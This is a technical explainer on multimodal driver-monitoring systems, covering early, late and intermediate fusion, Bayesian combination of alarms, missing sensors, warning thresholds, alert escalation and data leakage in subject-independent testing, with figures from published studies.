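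Early fusion is vulnerable to missing or misaligned data because it needs every measurement, correctly aligned, for each estimate. Longer lists of measurements also contain more chance patterns. If a steering sensor supplies hundreds of measurements and the camera supplies five, the classifier may find patterns in the steering data that hold only for the drivers in the training set.

Engineers can also combine the raw signals. Dontoh, Ivey and Aboah (2025) tried this in *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection*, using recordings from people's own cars. They placed the road video above the driver video in a single picture and trained three existing video networks to sort five-second clips into six categories, such as normal driving, head turned and personal grooming.

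| Network | Driver video only | Driver and road video |
|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | 43% | 53% |
| SlowFast | 53% | 46% |
| X3D-M | 55% | 53% |

Before rounding, SlowOnly gained 9.8 points, SlowFast lost 7.2 and X3D-M lost 2.0. Dontoh has also reported SlowOnly's gain as 4.9%, but that doesn't match the accuracies in the table.

The most accurate network used only the driver video, although road video should have helped because the people who labelled the clips had watched both views. Dontoh and colleagues suspect that SlowFast, which has a separate pathway for rapid movement, confused the movement of the road scene with the driver's. Another possible reason is that the input pictures were 224 by 224 pixels with or without the road, so adding it left fewer pixels for the driver. Even with road video, the networks still confused turned heads with other categories, although information about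 the road should be most useful for telling these apart.

Late fusion uses a separate detector for each signal and combines only their scores, for example by averaging them or taking a majority vote. Each detector can run at its own rate and over its own time window. Engineers can test the detectors one at a time, replace the camera without retraining the steering detector, and find out which signal led to a warning.

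However, a score leaves out detail. If the gaze detector passes on only "70% likely to be distracted", the final step cannot compare the direction of the glance with the direction of the turn. Simple averages can also mislead. If the camera's score is 0.9 and the speech detector's is 0.5 because the driver has said nothing, the average is 0.7, even though the silence is no reason to doubt the camera.

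Intermediate fusion is a compromise between early and late fusion. A separate network for each signal, called an encoder, turns the signal into an embedding like the ones used for speech. The system joins the embeddings, and a final classifier turns the result into an estimate. An embedding keeps more detail than a score and is more compact than the raw signal. Bodaghi and colleagues say that intermediate fusion usually performs better than either alternative but needs more computing power. Its mistakes are also harder to explain.

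Many intermediate systems use attention, which recalculates each embedding's weight at each moment. The network produces a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, from each signal. A closer match gives the signal a higher score. To turn the scores into weights, the network raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the scores are 2 for the camera, 1 for motion and 0 for speech, the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The combined embedding is the weighted sum of the signals' embeddings. In cross-attention, the query comes from one signal and the keys from another, so the car's motion could affect which moments of the video count most.

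With attention, the network learns from training examples how much weight to give each sensor, but these weights do not measure how reliable the sensor is. If none of the examples included a camera blinded by the sun, the network may keep giving the camera a high weight when that happens.

### Comparing combinations with the best single signal

A fair comparison of fusion methods changes only the fusion method. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Mixture-of-Modality-Experts with Holistic Token Learning for Fine-Grained Multimodal Visual Analytics*. They used one type of video network throughout to recognise 34 activities in the car from colour, infrared and depth video, which records how far each point is from the camera.

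| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour video alone | 76.7% |
| Early fusion | 67.3% |
| Late fusion | 78.5% |
| Multifuser, an earlier method that combines learned features | 82.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' mixture of experts | 83.9% |

Early fusion was nine points worse than colour video alone, and late fusion was barely two points better. The mixture of experts has a separate network, or expert, for each kind of video. A small network called a gate takes the experts' outputs and calculates a weight for each. The system multiplies each output by its weight, adds the results and classifies the activity. The weights change from clip to clip, so infrared can count for more in a dark cabin.

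However, the gain was tiny over the best earlier method, CM²-Net, which had already reached 83.9% with all three kinds of video and 83.5% with colour alone. The additional cameras helped more with rare activities. When every activity counted equally, CM²-Net scored 69.8% with colour video and 72.1% with all three, and the mixture of experts scored 73.8%. All the videos showed the driver from the same angle, so an arm in front of the face would probably spoil all three. Steering and speech signals would not have that problem, but the experiment included neither.

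*Multimodal Deep Learning for Driver Monitoring* (Rahman, 2025) combined face video and EEG, which are signals with less in common. The drowsiness detectors used data from 79 people, and Rahman always tested them on people who were not in the training data. The ranges in the table cover four versions, each using a different band of EEG frequencies.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EEG alone | 51.5–58.2% |
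| Older video network alone | 83.0% |
| Newer video network alone | 85.8% |
| EEG features joined to the older network's features | 80.5–80.9% |
| The same features combined with attention | 80.9–83.3% |
| EEG and newer video network trained together, with attention | 76.4–91.0% |

Simply joining the features made the detector worse than the camera alone. Rahman attributes this to the weak EEG features diluting the strong video ones. A car's weaker signals could dilute good camera data in the same way. Training the EEG and video encoders together worked much better with three of the EEG bands, probably because each encoder could learn what the other was missing. But with the fourth band, accuracy was nine points lower than with the newer video network alone. The 91.0% is the best of four attempts, so a new test would probably give a slightly lower figure.

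Rezaei and Azarmi's study suggests that the best type of fusion depends on the rest of the system. They filmed 30 drivers in a simulator with three cameras and combined general video features with measurements of the head, hands and body. In one version of the system, joining the two sets of features end to end gave an accuracy of 88.4%, and cross-attention gave 92.8%. After they changed how an earlier step merged the camera views, joining the features end to end gave 95.1% and cross-attention gave 93.2%.

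These percentages are less impressive than they look because, by the published counts, only about 41 of the 398 test videos showed a driver who was ready to take over. A system that labeled every video "not ready" would have been right about 90% of the time.

### A worked example with probabilities

Late fusion can combine alarms with Bayes' rule, which is better than averaging because it accounts for how often each alarm is right and how rare drowsiness is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the driver is drowsy in 2% of one-minute stretches, or 200 out of 10,000.

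- The camera alarm goes off in 80% of drowsy minutes and 5% of alert ones.
- The steering alarm goes off in 50% of drowsy minutes and 10% of alert ones.
- The speech software reports a tired voice in 60% of drowsy minutes with speech and 45% of alert ones.

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. It is 16 for the camera, 5 for steering and 1.33 for speech. The table shows how many of the 10,000 minutes remain after each piece of evidence.

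| Evidence | Drowsy minutes | Alert minutes | Chance of drowsiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Camera alarm | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Camera and steering alarms | 80 | 49 | 62% |
| Both alarms and a tired voice | 48 | 22 | 69% |

The camera alarm is the most informative, but three out of four camera alarms are still false because drivers are alert so much of the time. The steering alarm is much weaker and would alone raise the chance of drowsiness only to 9%. When both alarms go off, the driver is more likely than not to be drowsy.

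Software can get the same result without counting minutes by using odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The starting odds are 2 ÷ 98, or 0.0204. Multiplying them by 16, 5 and 1.33 gives odds of 2.18, which convert to a probability of 2.18 ÷ 3.18, or 69%.

The speech figures are invented but realistic. Thoret and colleagues' software had a balanced accuracy of 56% on new speakers. If its miss rate and false-alarm rate were equal, its likelihood ratio would be 56 ÷ 44, or about 1.3.

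If the driver says nothing, the estimate stays at 62%. This assumes that drowsy and alert drivers are equally likely to be silent, which gives silence a likelihood ratio of 1. Drowsy drivers may talk a little less, but drivers are usually silent because nobody else is in the car.

A working camera that raises no alarm, unlike a blinded one, is evidence that the driver is alert. A working camera raises no alarm in 20% of drowsy minutes and 95% of alert ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.21. When the steering alarm goes off, the chance of drowsiness is about 2% if the camera is working and raises no alarm, and 9% if the sun is blinding it. Software that records a blinded camera as "no alarm" would therefore underestimate the chance of drowsiness by a factor of more than four.

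### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the alarms' errors are independent, so that a false camera alarm does not make a false steering alarm more likely. In a car, the two false alarms often share a cause. For example, when a driver who is not drowsy looks down to read a message, the camera may report drowsiness because the driver's eyelids are lowered. The car also drifts, and the driver then corrects it sharply, which may set off the steering alarm.

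Suppose the steering alarm goes off in 10% of alert minutes overall, but in a third of the alert minutes with a camera alarm. Its likelihood ratio after a camera alarm is then 50% divided by 33%, or 1.5 instead of 5. About 163 of the 490 alert minutes with a camera alarm now also have a steering alarm, compared with 49 before. When both alarms go off, the driver is drowsy in 80 of 243 minutes, or 33% instead of 62%. A warning may still be justified because the driver is reading a message, but it should be about distraction.

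Repeated alarms from one sensor cause the same problem. If the camera alarm goes off two minutes in a row and the software multiplies the odds by 16 each time, the estimate jumps from 2% to 84%. But a driver with naturally narrow eyes could set off the alarm every minute, and the second alarm would then add no new evidence.

Time of day is also easy to count twice. An engineer might reasonably raise the starting chance from 2% to 10% at three in the morning, and a camera alarm alone would then raise it to 64%. But some steering systems, such as Mercedes-Benz's Attention Assist, already use the time of day and the length of the drive. If the steering score includes the time of day, the starting chance should not be adjusted for it as well.

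Engineers can fix this by measuring the alarms together. They can take the minutes when the driver is alert but the camera alarm goes off, and count how often the steering alarm goes off too, though they need many hours of driving to collect enough of these minutes. They can also train a simple classifier on the separate scores, which learns to give less weight to signals that tend to be wrong together. Either method can only account for shared causes that occur in the recordings, so data from volunteers who never touch their phones would not show the problem with text messages.

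### When a sensor is missing or unreliable

*IC3M* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes missing signals in cars to lighting, vibration, obstructions and sensor limits. Many systems fill the gaps with zeros, which is risky because zero can be a real measurement. A PERCLOS of zero, for example, means that the driver's eyes were never closed. When Fang and colleagues replaced 10% to 40% of the heartbeat data with zeros during training, the detector became less accurate.

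When a signal is missing, one proposed approach is to reconstruct it. Software learns how the signals usually go together, then estimates the missing signal's features from the remaining ones, so that a classifier that expects a complete set of inputs can keep working. But the reconstruction contains no new information about the driver. If the system estimates eyelid closure from the steering, it must not treat that estimate as independent confirmation of a steering alarm.

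If a sensor is working badly rather than missing, the system can give it a lower weight, as it can with single video frames in bad light. In the Bayesian example, one way to do this is to raise the likelihood ratio to the power of the weight. At full weight, the camera alarm has a ratio of 16 and gives a 25% chance of drowsiness. At a weight of 0.5, the ratio falls to 4, the square root of 16, and the chance to 8%. At a weight of zero, the alarm has no effect. A better method is to measure the camera's sensitivity and false alarm rate in low sun and use the ratio for those conditions, but that needs a lot of labelled driving data from low sun.

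A gate can exclude a faulty sensor completely. *M3F-UAV* (2026), which is about drones rather than cars, describes an additional classifier that labels each sensor's data as normal or failed. Only data labeled normal reaches the fusion step, so a camera flagged as failed can't distort the combined estimate. However, the classifier was trained on simple simulated failures, and real ones may look different. For example, a smear on the lens might leave the picture looking normal but make every eyelid measurement slightly wrong.

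Training can also prepare a system for missing sensors. In modality dropout, engineers randomly remove signals from some training examples so that the network can't depend on any one of them. *PULSE* (2026) reports a test on recordings of everyday activities, again outside cars, with each signal removed 30% of the time during training. When motion-capture data was missing during testing, dropout raised the F1 score by 0.056, to 0.338. It did not reduce performance when all the signals were present. The same network scored 0.480 with the motion-capture data, so dropout recovered only part of the loss.

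When the remaining signals are not good enough, the system should report the driver's state as unknown. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that makes this decision. The system uses cabin video, heart rate and skin conductance to estimate whether driving is placing a high or low demand on the driver. The gate then estimates how likely that answer is to be right, based on the classifier's confidence, the quality of the heart and skin signals, and whether adding them changed the answer from video alone. If that likelihood is too low, the system gives no estimate and takes a cautious safety measure instead.

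The gate cut the share of high-demand cases that the system wrongly accepted as low-demand from 17.37% to about 5%. This large improvement has to be weighed against how often the system gave no answer, because a gate that always refused would never wrongly accept anything. Refusals are also a drawback if each one triggers a warning. Qiu and colleagues also found that a setting chosen on one group of recordings could work less well on unusual groups, so the 5% might not hold for every kind of driver.

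A car needs to treat "unknown" differently from "alert". If the camera can't track the driver's eyes and lane centring is steering, the system has almost no evidence about drowsiness. It could tell the driver that monitoring is unavailable, or switch lane centring off. Still displaying a normal status would falsely reassure the driver.

### What each signal adds

Researchers find out what a signal contributes by running an ablation, which means removing the signal and measuring how much worse the system performs. They can retrain the system without the signal to judge whether the sensor is worth its cost, or switch the signal off in a finished system to judge how well the system would work if the signal failed. The second method usually makes the signal look more important, because the system was not trained to work without it.

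Qiu and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The system scored 0.74 with all its signals, higher than with video alone or with heart rate and skin conductance alone. Because the driving scenario determined the label, the researchers also checked whether the network had just learned to recognise the scenario. They concluded that the scores contained further information about individual cases, but could not show that the exact timing of the heart and skin signals mattered. Slowly changing signals may still be useful without precise timing.

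In Rezaei and Azarmi's study, accuracy was 43% using measurements of the head alone, 69% using the hands, 71% using body posture, and 87% using all three together. This order makes sense for the task, because a driver can look at the road while holding a tablet and not be ready to steer. So few of the test drivers were ready that the differences between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

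For distraction, Dontoh later combined video with sound and inertial signals, starting from *ImageBind* (2023), a model that puts several kinds of data into one embedding space. Its developers trained it on pairs that always included a picture or video, such as a video with its sound or with the matching motion data. Related sounds, movements and pictures then have similar embeddings, even if the model never received the sound and the movement together in training. Starting from this model reduces the driving data needed to learn how the signals relate.

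Dontoh adapted the model to driving by training a small number of additional weights, and compared twelve combinations of signals and fusion methods. Video was the most useful signal. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.821, 2.9 percentage points above the video-only baseline. Sound and motion helped most when the video was ambiguous.

The gain from the additional signals may be smaller than 2.9 points, because the baseline was the original model with no adaptation to driving, while the best model had both the adaptation and the additional signals. Comparing the best model with an adapted video-only model would separate the two effects. Cars already have microphones and inertial sensors, so even a small average gain could be worthwhile if it comes mostly from cases that the camera gets wrong.

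### Face, motion and speech together

No published test seems to have combined the driver's face, the vehicle's motion and speech to detect drowsiness. Greer and colleagues describe speech as a relatively unexplored way to detect impairment in vehicles, and say researchers rarely evaluate it alongside measures of driving.

- Dontoh used video, sound and motion, but to detect distraction.
- Jirjees and colleagues combined cameras, an inertial sensor in the vehicle and a heart-rate monitor to detect fatigue. They report 90.1% accuracy, but from preliminary tests with a single driver.
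- Bodaghi and colleagues combined facial features, driving data, grip, posture and wristband signals. Using all the groups of signals gave the best results for drowsiness, but there was no speech.

Bodaghi and colleagues' result is also less certain than it looks. They divided the data into five parts for testing, with drowsiness levels balanced across the parts, but do not report keeping each driver's data in one part. Since the measurements were a quarter of a second apart, almost identical moments from the same drive could have been in both the training and the test data. More signals would then make it easier to recognise a particular drive, whether or not they helped to detect drowsiness.

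A proper test of all three signals would record the same drivers on the road, both rested and short of sleep, and compare a face-and-motion system with one that also used speech. It would need to report results for the minutes with speech separately, because a small study could easily miss the improvement across all minutes. For example, if drivers talk in 5% of minutes, errors are equally common in all minutes, and adding speech corrects one error in ten while drivers are talking, it would correct only one error in 200 overall.

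### A production hybrid: the DS 7 Crossback

Carmakers have had more success combining two signals. DS, a French brand, has offered a hybrid system in the DS 7 Crossback since 2018. According to Deans and colleagues, an infrared camera above the steering column monitors the driver's eyes, eyelids and neck for signs of drowsiness or distraction, while a forward camera tracks the car's position relative to the lane markings and detects sudden or unexpected steering movements. The car gives an audible and a visual warning. The forward camera was already there for automatic emergency braking and other assistance, so the system adds only the driver-facing camera.

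The driver camera and lane tracking complement each other well, because the camera also works in town and lane tracking still works when the camera can't measure the eyes. Deans and colleagues expect such combinations to be the most robust systems for carmakers to build in, though they think a camera alone can also work well.

The gain from a hybrid depends on the rule for combining its alarms. The figures from the Bayesian example show the difference between two simple rules, assuming the alarms err independently.

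| Rule | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 80% | 5% |
| Warn if either alarm goes off | 90% | 14.5% |
| Warn only if both go off | 40% | 0.5% |

With one decision a minute, the "either" rule would give an alert driver almost nine false alarms an hour, and the "both" rule about one every three hours. If the alarms share a cause, as in the text-message example, the "both" rule's false-alarm rate more than triples, to 1.7%. A system that combines the scores themselves instead of yes-or-no alarms can use a rule between these two, such as warning on a very strong camera signal alone or on two moderate signals together.

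Any rule for combining the signals has to change when one of them becomes unavailable. For example, a system that still required both alarms while lane centring was on might never give a warning.

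## Turning the estimate into a warning

Every method of combining the signals produces an estimate, such as a 62% chance that the driver is drowsy, which the car compares with a warning threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous drivers but also bothers more safe ones, and raising it does the opposite. Only better evidence reduces both missed detections and false alarms at the same time.

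*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) shows how sharply false alarms can increase when a threshold is loosened to detect more events. The software is meant to predict when a driver is about to take over from the car's automation. With a strict threshold, it detected 33% of takeovers and raised a false alarm in 2.3% of uneventful stretches of driving. With a looser one, it detected 57% of takeovers, less than twice as many, but the false alarm rate more than quadrupled to 10.0%.

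The looser setting also shows how easily false alarm rates can mislead. The software made several decisions in each stretch, and one wrong decision made the whole stretch count as wrong. It was wrong in 5.3% of decisions but 10.0% of stretches. Neither figure gives the number of false alarms per hour, which is what a driver notices.

### What each mistake costs

The right threshold depends on what the car does next. Let p be the chance that the driver is in danger, B the benefit of acting if so, and C the cost of acting if not. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

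p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose, using invented values, that a coffee-cup symbol does 10 units of good when it is right and 1 unit of harm when it is wrong. The car should show it whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or 9%. Stopping the car might do 100 units of good when it is right but 500 units of harm when it is wrong, because a lorry could hit a car that stops on a motorway for no reason. The threshold is then 500 ÷ 600, or 83%. In the earlier Bayesian example, a camera alarm gave a 25% chance of drowsiness, and a steering alarm raised it to 62%. Both chances are high enough to show the symbol but too low to stop the car.

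Sometimes the more serious mistake is to assume that the driver is fine. Deans and colleagues describe automated cars that let the driver watch a film but can prompt them to take over within, say, 10 seconds. Such a car needs strong evidence that the driver is awake, so even a modest chance that the driver is asleep should count against relying on them.

Researchers often choose a threshold without considering the consequences of false alarms and missed drowsiness. In *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program*, a reissue of a 2022 report for the American road-safety regulator, Brown, Gasper and colleagues (2026) describe drowsiness detectors that each combine the votes of 500 decision trees. They looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which fell between 85 and 136 votes, so a detector could call a driver drowsy when only 17% of its trees voted that way. This is a reasonable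 way to compare detectors, but it gives a point of sensitivity the same value as a point of specificity, even though drivers spend far more time alert than drowsy.

### Rare danger and false alarms

Suppose a system decides once a minute whether to warn the driver, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the results over 10,000 minutes of driving, again with invented figures.

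| Share of minutes that are drowsy | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |

An alert driver gets a false alarm about every 100 minutes in both rows, but in the second row, a driver who dismisses an alarm is nearly always right. Restoring precision to 45% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, or one false alarm in 17 hours of alert driving.

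Real detectors can be much further from that. Brown and colleagues' final version, which used steering and pedal data, had a sensitivity of 77%, a specificity of 82% and a precision of 58%. Those figures imply that about a quarter of the test cases were drowsy. If only 1% had been, precision would have been 4%. The detector also classified 26% of daytime driving as drowsy, although the drivers were verifiably awake. Brown and colleagues point out that the precision figure is partly unfair because it counts drowsiness detected before the car leaves its lane as a false alarm, but this doesn't explain the daytime result.

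### A thousand wrong frames an hour

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the software misjudges 1% of them, it makes 1,080 mistakes, or one every 3.3 seconds on average. A system that warned on single frames would be unusable, so designers require more evidence before a warning.

One method is smoothing, in which the system compares a running average with the threshold. For example, it could update the average once a second like this:

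new average = 0.1 × latest score + 0.9 × old average

If the true score is 0 and the software gives a 1 for one second, the average rises only to 0.1. But if the driver's eyes really close and the score stays at 1, the average takes seven seconds to pass 0.5, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 194 metres. Raising the weight of the latest score from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the wait to two seconds, but then two wrong scores in a row can set off a false alarm.

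Another method is to sound the alarm only when positive decisions persist. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025), which is about surges of liquid, gives a simple version. A counter goes up by one with each positive decision and returns to zero with each negative one, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a set number. If that number is ten, the alarm comes nine decisions later than it would without the rule. It may not come at all if a reflection makes one frame look like an open eye and resets the counter. A rule such as "eight of the last ten" tolerates isolated errors like this.

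A persistence requirement also misses events shorter than its threshold. The median microsleep in the simulator recordings described earlier lasted 3.4 seconds, so a 3.4-second threshold would miss about half of the microsleeps.

Using separate thresholds for starting and ending an alarm, known as hysteresis, prevents repeated alarms when the score fluctuates around a single threshold. Suppose successive scores are 0.72, 0.68, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.71. With a single threshold of 0.70, the driver gets three alarms. If the alarm starts above 0.70 and ends only below 0.50, the driver gets one. However, that alarm can continue after the driver has recovered, and hysteresis does not prevent the first false alarm.

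### Errors that come in runs

If frame errors were independent, requiring three positive frames in a row would almost eliminate false alarms. The chance of three consecutive errors would be one in a million, or about one false alarm every nine hours. Waiting for three frames would delay the alarm by less than a tenth of a second.

The cause of an error usually lasts longer than a frame. Ten seconds of low sun can cause errors in 300 frames in a row. Fewer than four such spells would account for all 1,080 wrong frames in the hour, and each would pass a two-second persistence rule.

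Longer windows have the same problem. Brown and colleagues' software analysed the last 60 seconds of driving every six seconds, so neighbouring windows shared 54 seconds of data, and two "drowsy" results in a row were largely the same result. Errors in windows that don't overlap can still share a cause, such as a driver's narrow eyes or a winding road. Suppose 5% of an alert driver's windows are wrong. If the errors were independent, two consecutive windows would both be wrong 0.25% of the time. If a wrong window is followed by another 60% of the time, both are wrong 3% of the time, which is twelve times as often. Engineers have to measure this repeat rate from recordings of alert drivers before they can predict how much a persistence rule will help.

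Real drowsiness also persists, and software can use this. Brown and colleagues added a hidden Markov model, which uses the current evidence and the driver's recent state to estimate drowsiness, since sensors can't measure it directly. At each six-second step, their model gave an awake driver a 0.1% chance of becoming drowsy and a drowsy driver a 1% chance of waking up. On average, a drowsy spell would then last ten minutes, and the driver would be drowsy about 9% of the time. That is plausible for the night drives in the experiment but surely too high for a morning commute. The AUC rose from 0.67 for the original steering detector to 0.87, though some of this gain came from adding pedal data and improving the steering measures.

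### How long to watch before deciding

Massoz, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2018), in *Multi-Timescale Drowsiness Characterization Based on a Video of a Driver’s Face*, measured how waiting longer affects detection. They kept young adults awake for up to 30 hours, filmed them during reaction-time tests and trained software to detect slow reactions from their eyelids. They tested it on 29 people, leaving each person out of the training data for their own test. The false alarm rates below are per decision, and the precision figures are calculated from the published counts.

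| Video analysed | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 59% | 28% | 22% |
| 15 seconds | 72% | 11% | 29% |
| 30 seconds | 76% | 10% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 74% | 5% | 29% |

Most of the improvement came from the first ten extra seconds. After that, the false alarm rate kept falling but precision hardly changed, because drowsy cases also fell, from 12% of the total at 5 seconds to 3% at 60. The results aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers labelled the shortest window by a single reaction time and the longer ones by averages, which are easier to predict.

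Detection over short windows is more accurate when the software also uses data from earlier in the drive. A long blink, for example, is more likely to be a lapse if the driver has been blinking slowly for the past minute. When Massoz and colleagues removed the information from the longer windows, the accuracy of the five-second detector fell from 71% to 62%.

The window can also vary in length. *Confidence-driven adaptive time window for real-time driver fatigue detection* (Xie and Xiao, 2026) describes software that uses a window of 5 to 10 seconds when its confidence is high and 20 to 30 seconds when it is low. Compared with a fixed 15-second window, this reduced the false alarm rate from 12.8% to 8.3%, while missed detections stayed about the same, going from 18.1% to 17.6%. However, the average window was 8.7 seconds for alert drivers and 19.2 seconds for tired ones, so the drivers who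 most needed a warning typically waited about four seconds longer than with the fixed window.

### Adjusting for the driver and the road

Waiting longer before issuing a warning doesn't prevent false alarms for a driver whose normal face looks drowsy to the software. An average false alarm rate of 1% per minute could mean that nine drivers get no false alarms and a tenth gets six an hour. A personal baseline can fix this, but the software first has to learn it while the driver is alert.

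Whether a glance away from the road signals distraction depends partly on the driving situation. *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness through Driver Monitoring* (Miller, Herbers and colleagues, 2022) used General Motors recordings of everyday driving to improve a distraction detector. The detector's false alarms were concentrated at low speed, where drivers look around more, and it often mistook turning at a junction or checking the next lane for distraction. The researchers therefore made one version ignore glances below 8 km/h and give more weight to glances away from the road as speed rose.

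Allowances like these can cause a system to miss a driver who reads a message while turning, or one who texts at walking pace beside a school. Brown and colleagues' drowsiness detector worked only above 40 mph (64 km/h), partly because the city section of their simulator route had produced too few drowsy lane departures to test it on.

Heavy traffic could justify either a higher or a lower warning threshold. AutoSens' *Adaptive Driver Risk Assessment Using In-Cabin Vision and Vehicle Motion Signal* (2026), a conference talk summary, describes a system that becomes more sensitive in complex situations and less sensitive in easy ones. It claims fewer false alerts but gives no figures. The approach is sensible because a glance at the radio is more dangerous in heavy traffic than on an empty road. But good drivers also look around more in heavy traffic, so the system has to distinguish useful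 glances from distracted ones before it becomes stricter.

### Four time scales

A single timer can't cover every dangerous state. The time spans below are rough guides for a designer, not measured optimum settings.

| State | What the system tracks | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| Long glance | Time since the driver looked away from the road | About 2 seconds |
| Repeated short glances | Total time looking away, less some credit for looking back | 10–30 seconds |
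| Microsleep | Length of the current eye closure | 1–3 seconds |
| Gradual drowsiness | PERCLOS, slow blinks, lane variation | One to several minutes |

Miller and colleagues cite research in which looking away for more than two seconds in total at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A timer that measures each glance separately misses many such cases. Fernández and colleagues explain that when a task gets longer or harder, drivers usually make more glances at it, not longer ones. *Adaptive automation* reports an experiment in which the car took over from distracted drivers. Some drivers switched so quickly between the road and another task that the automation never started.

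A buffer that triggers a warning when it is empty can handle both single long glances and repeated short ones. Suppose it starts at two seconds, drains while the driver looks away and refills at the same speed while they look at the road. One two-second glance empties it. Three one-second glances at a phone, separated by half-second looks at the road, also empty it, so the warning comes after four seconds even though no glance lasted longer than one.

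Glances can also drain the buffer at different speeds. In Miller and colleagues' original detector, a second spent looking at the instruments or rear-view mirror counted as a third of a second, and a second spent on a side mirror as two-thirds. After adjusting the settings, they got better overall results from buffers than from neural networks, probably because they had little training data. One network identified almost 60% of very distracted drivers but also classified about 30% of drivers with little or no distraction as very distracted.

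*Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* (Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher, 2021) assigns a separate buffer to each place a driver should check. The mirror buffer drains until the driver looks in the mirror, and the algorithm requires more checking on an on-ramp. A driver who stares straight ahead while joining a motorway would therefore count as inattentive, which a simple eyes-off-road timer cannot detect. The car needs data on the road layout for this, and Ahlström and colleagues demonstrated the method only in a simulator, with 16 bus drivers.

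### From a coffee cup to a controlled stop

A coffee-cup symbol suits gradual drowsiness, because the driver has time to notice it and find somewhere to rest. It is useless during a microsleep or a long look at a phone, because the driver won't see it. Sound and seat vibration work even when the driver's eyes are closed. A false vibration may be less embarrassing than a false chime, because only the driver feels it.

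Brown and colleagues compared these forms in an advanced simulator. Forty-eight people aged 21 to 34 drove for about 35 minutes on each of two nights and received symbols with sounds, seat vibration, or both. Half got a single-stage alert. The others got three stages, which rose from a white symbol with one beep to a red symbol with loud repeated beeps, or from one seat pulse to repeated pulses. The software held each stage for at least 60 seconds, then moved up a stage if the driver still seemed drowsy and down if not.

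Drivers with alerts kept a steadier speed and lane position, and had slightly fewer drowsy lane departures, than 24 people who had driven the same route without alerts in an earlier experiment. The staged alerts worked better than the single ones, though drivers who stayed drowsy also received more of them, which could explain some of the difference. Sound and vibration worked about equally well, but with only eight drivers for each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Escalating this slowly makes sense only for gradual drowsiness, because the third stage came at least two minutes after the first, and a car at 100 km/h covers 3.3 kilometres in that time.

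The alerts did not make drivers feel significantly less sleepy. Gaspar, Brown and colleagues warn in *Evaluating driver drowsiness countermeasures* that alerts may not keep people awake on drives of several hours, so it matters whether they persuade drivers to stop. AutoVision News reports that in a later experiment with long drives, the coffee cup came with a sound and a text suggesting a break, and the alert stayed on until the driver cleared it. Requiring a response makes an alert harder to overlook, but it also makes false alerts more annoying, and drivers may ignore or disable an annoying system. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, therefore limits false alerts.

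A car can also use the estimate without showing it to the driver. If the driver is looking away, the car can give a collision warning or start emergency braking slightly earlier. At 100 km/h, starting half a second earlier gains 14 metres. Fernández and colleagues add that the car can hold back a collision warning when the driver is already facing the road, to avoid needless warnings. A mistaken estimate matters only when there is also an obstacle ahead, so the threshold can be lower than for a chime. The braking system still needs good evidence of the obstacle, because braking hard without one could cause a crash.

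A controlled stop needs the strongest evidence, and a good way to get it is to warn the driver first and check for a response. In an invented example, the car estimates a 25% chance that the driver is asleep or unconscious. It sounds a loud alarm and asks the driver to press a button within ten seconds. Suppose 90% of such drivers and 2% of alert ones fail to do so. If the driver doesn't press the button, the odds rise by a factor of 45 and the chance becomes 94%, above the 83% that justified stopping. If the driver does press it, the chance falls to about 3%.

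At 100 km/h the car travels 278 metres in those ten seconds, so it should begin to slow down gently while it waits and keep itself in its lane if it can. Pressing the button, like answering a spoken question, shows only that the driver was awake at that moment, so the car should cancel the stop but keep its estimate of drowsiness high.

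## Testing on drivers the system has not seen

A designer who sets a warning threshold needs to know how often the detector is wrong. Published papers are a poor guide because many report accuracies above 95% after testing the software on the same people it was trained on. In a car, the software has to monitor drivers whose faces, voices and steering habits are new to it. The most useful figure therefore comes from a subject-independent test, in which the test drivers are not in the training data.

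### How a random split leaks the answer

Researchers train a detector on part of their data and test it on the rest. The easiest way to split a video collection is to pool all the frames and pick, say, 20% at random for the test. But at 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, and a test frame has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. The detector can then classify the test frame correctly by matching it to a near copy, even if it has learned nothing about drowsiness.

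Keeping all the frames of a clip in either the training set or the test set removes most of the near copies, but the same person can still appear in both sets. If most of that person's clips show the same state, software can classify them correctly by recognising the face or, in speech recordings, the voice. Filming everyone in both states helps, but if each state is filmed in a single session, the software may rely on differences in clothes, seat position or daylight. Engineers call all of these problems data leakage.

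The same leakage occurs with other signals. *The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning* describes EEG recordings of 12 people in a driving simulator, with five minutes labelled normal and five minutes labelled fatigued for each person. The recordings were cut into 7,200 one-second pieces, and half were chosen at random for training. Anything that changed between a person's normal and fatigued recordings, such as an electrode slowly losing contact, could help software tell them apart.

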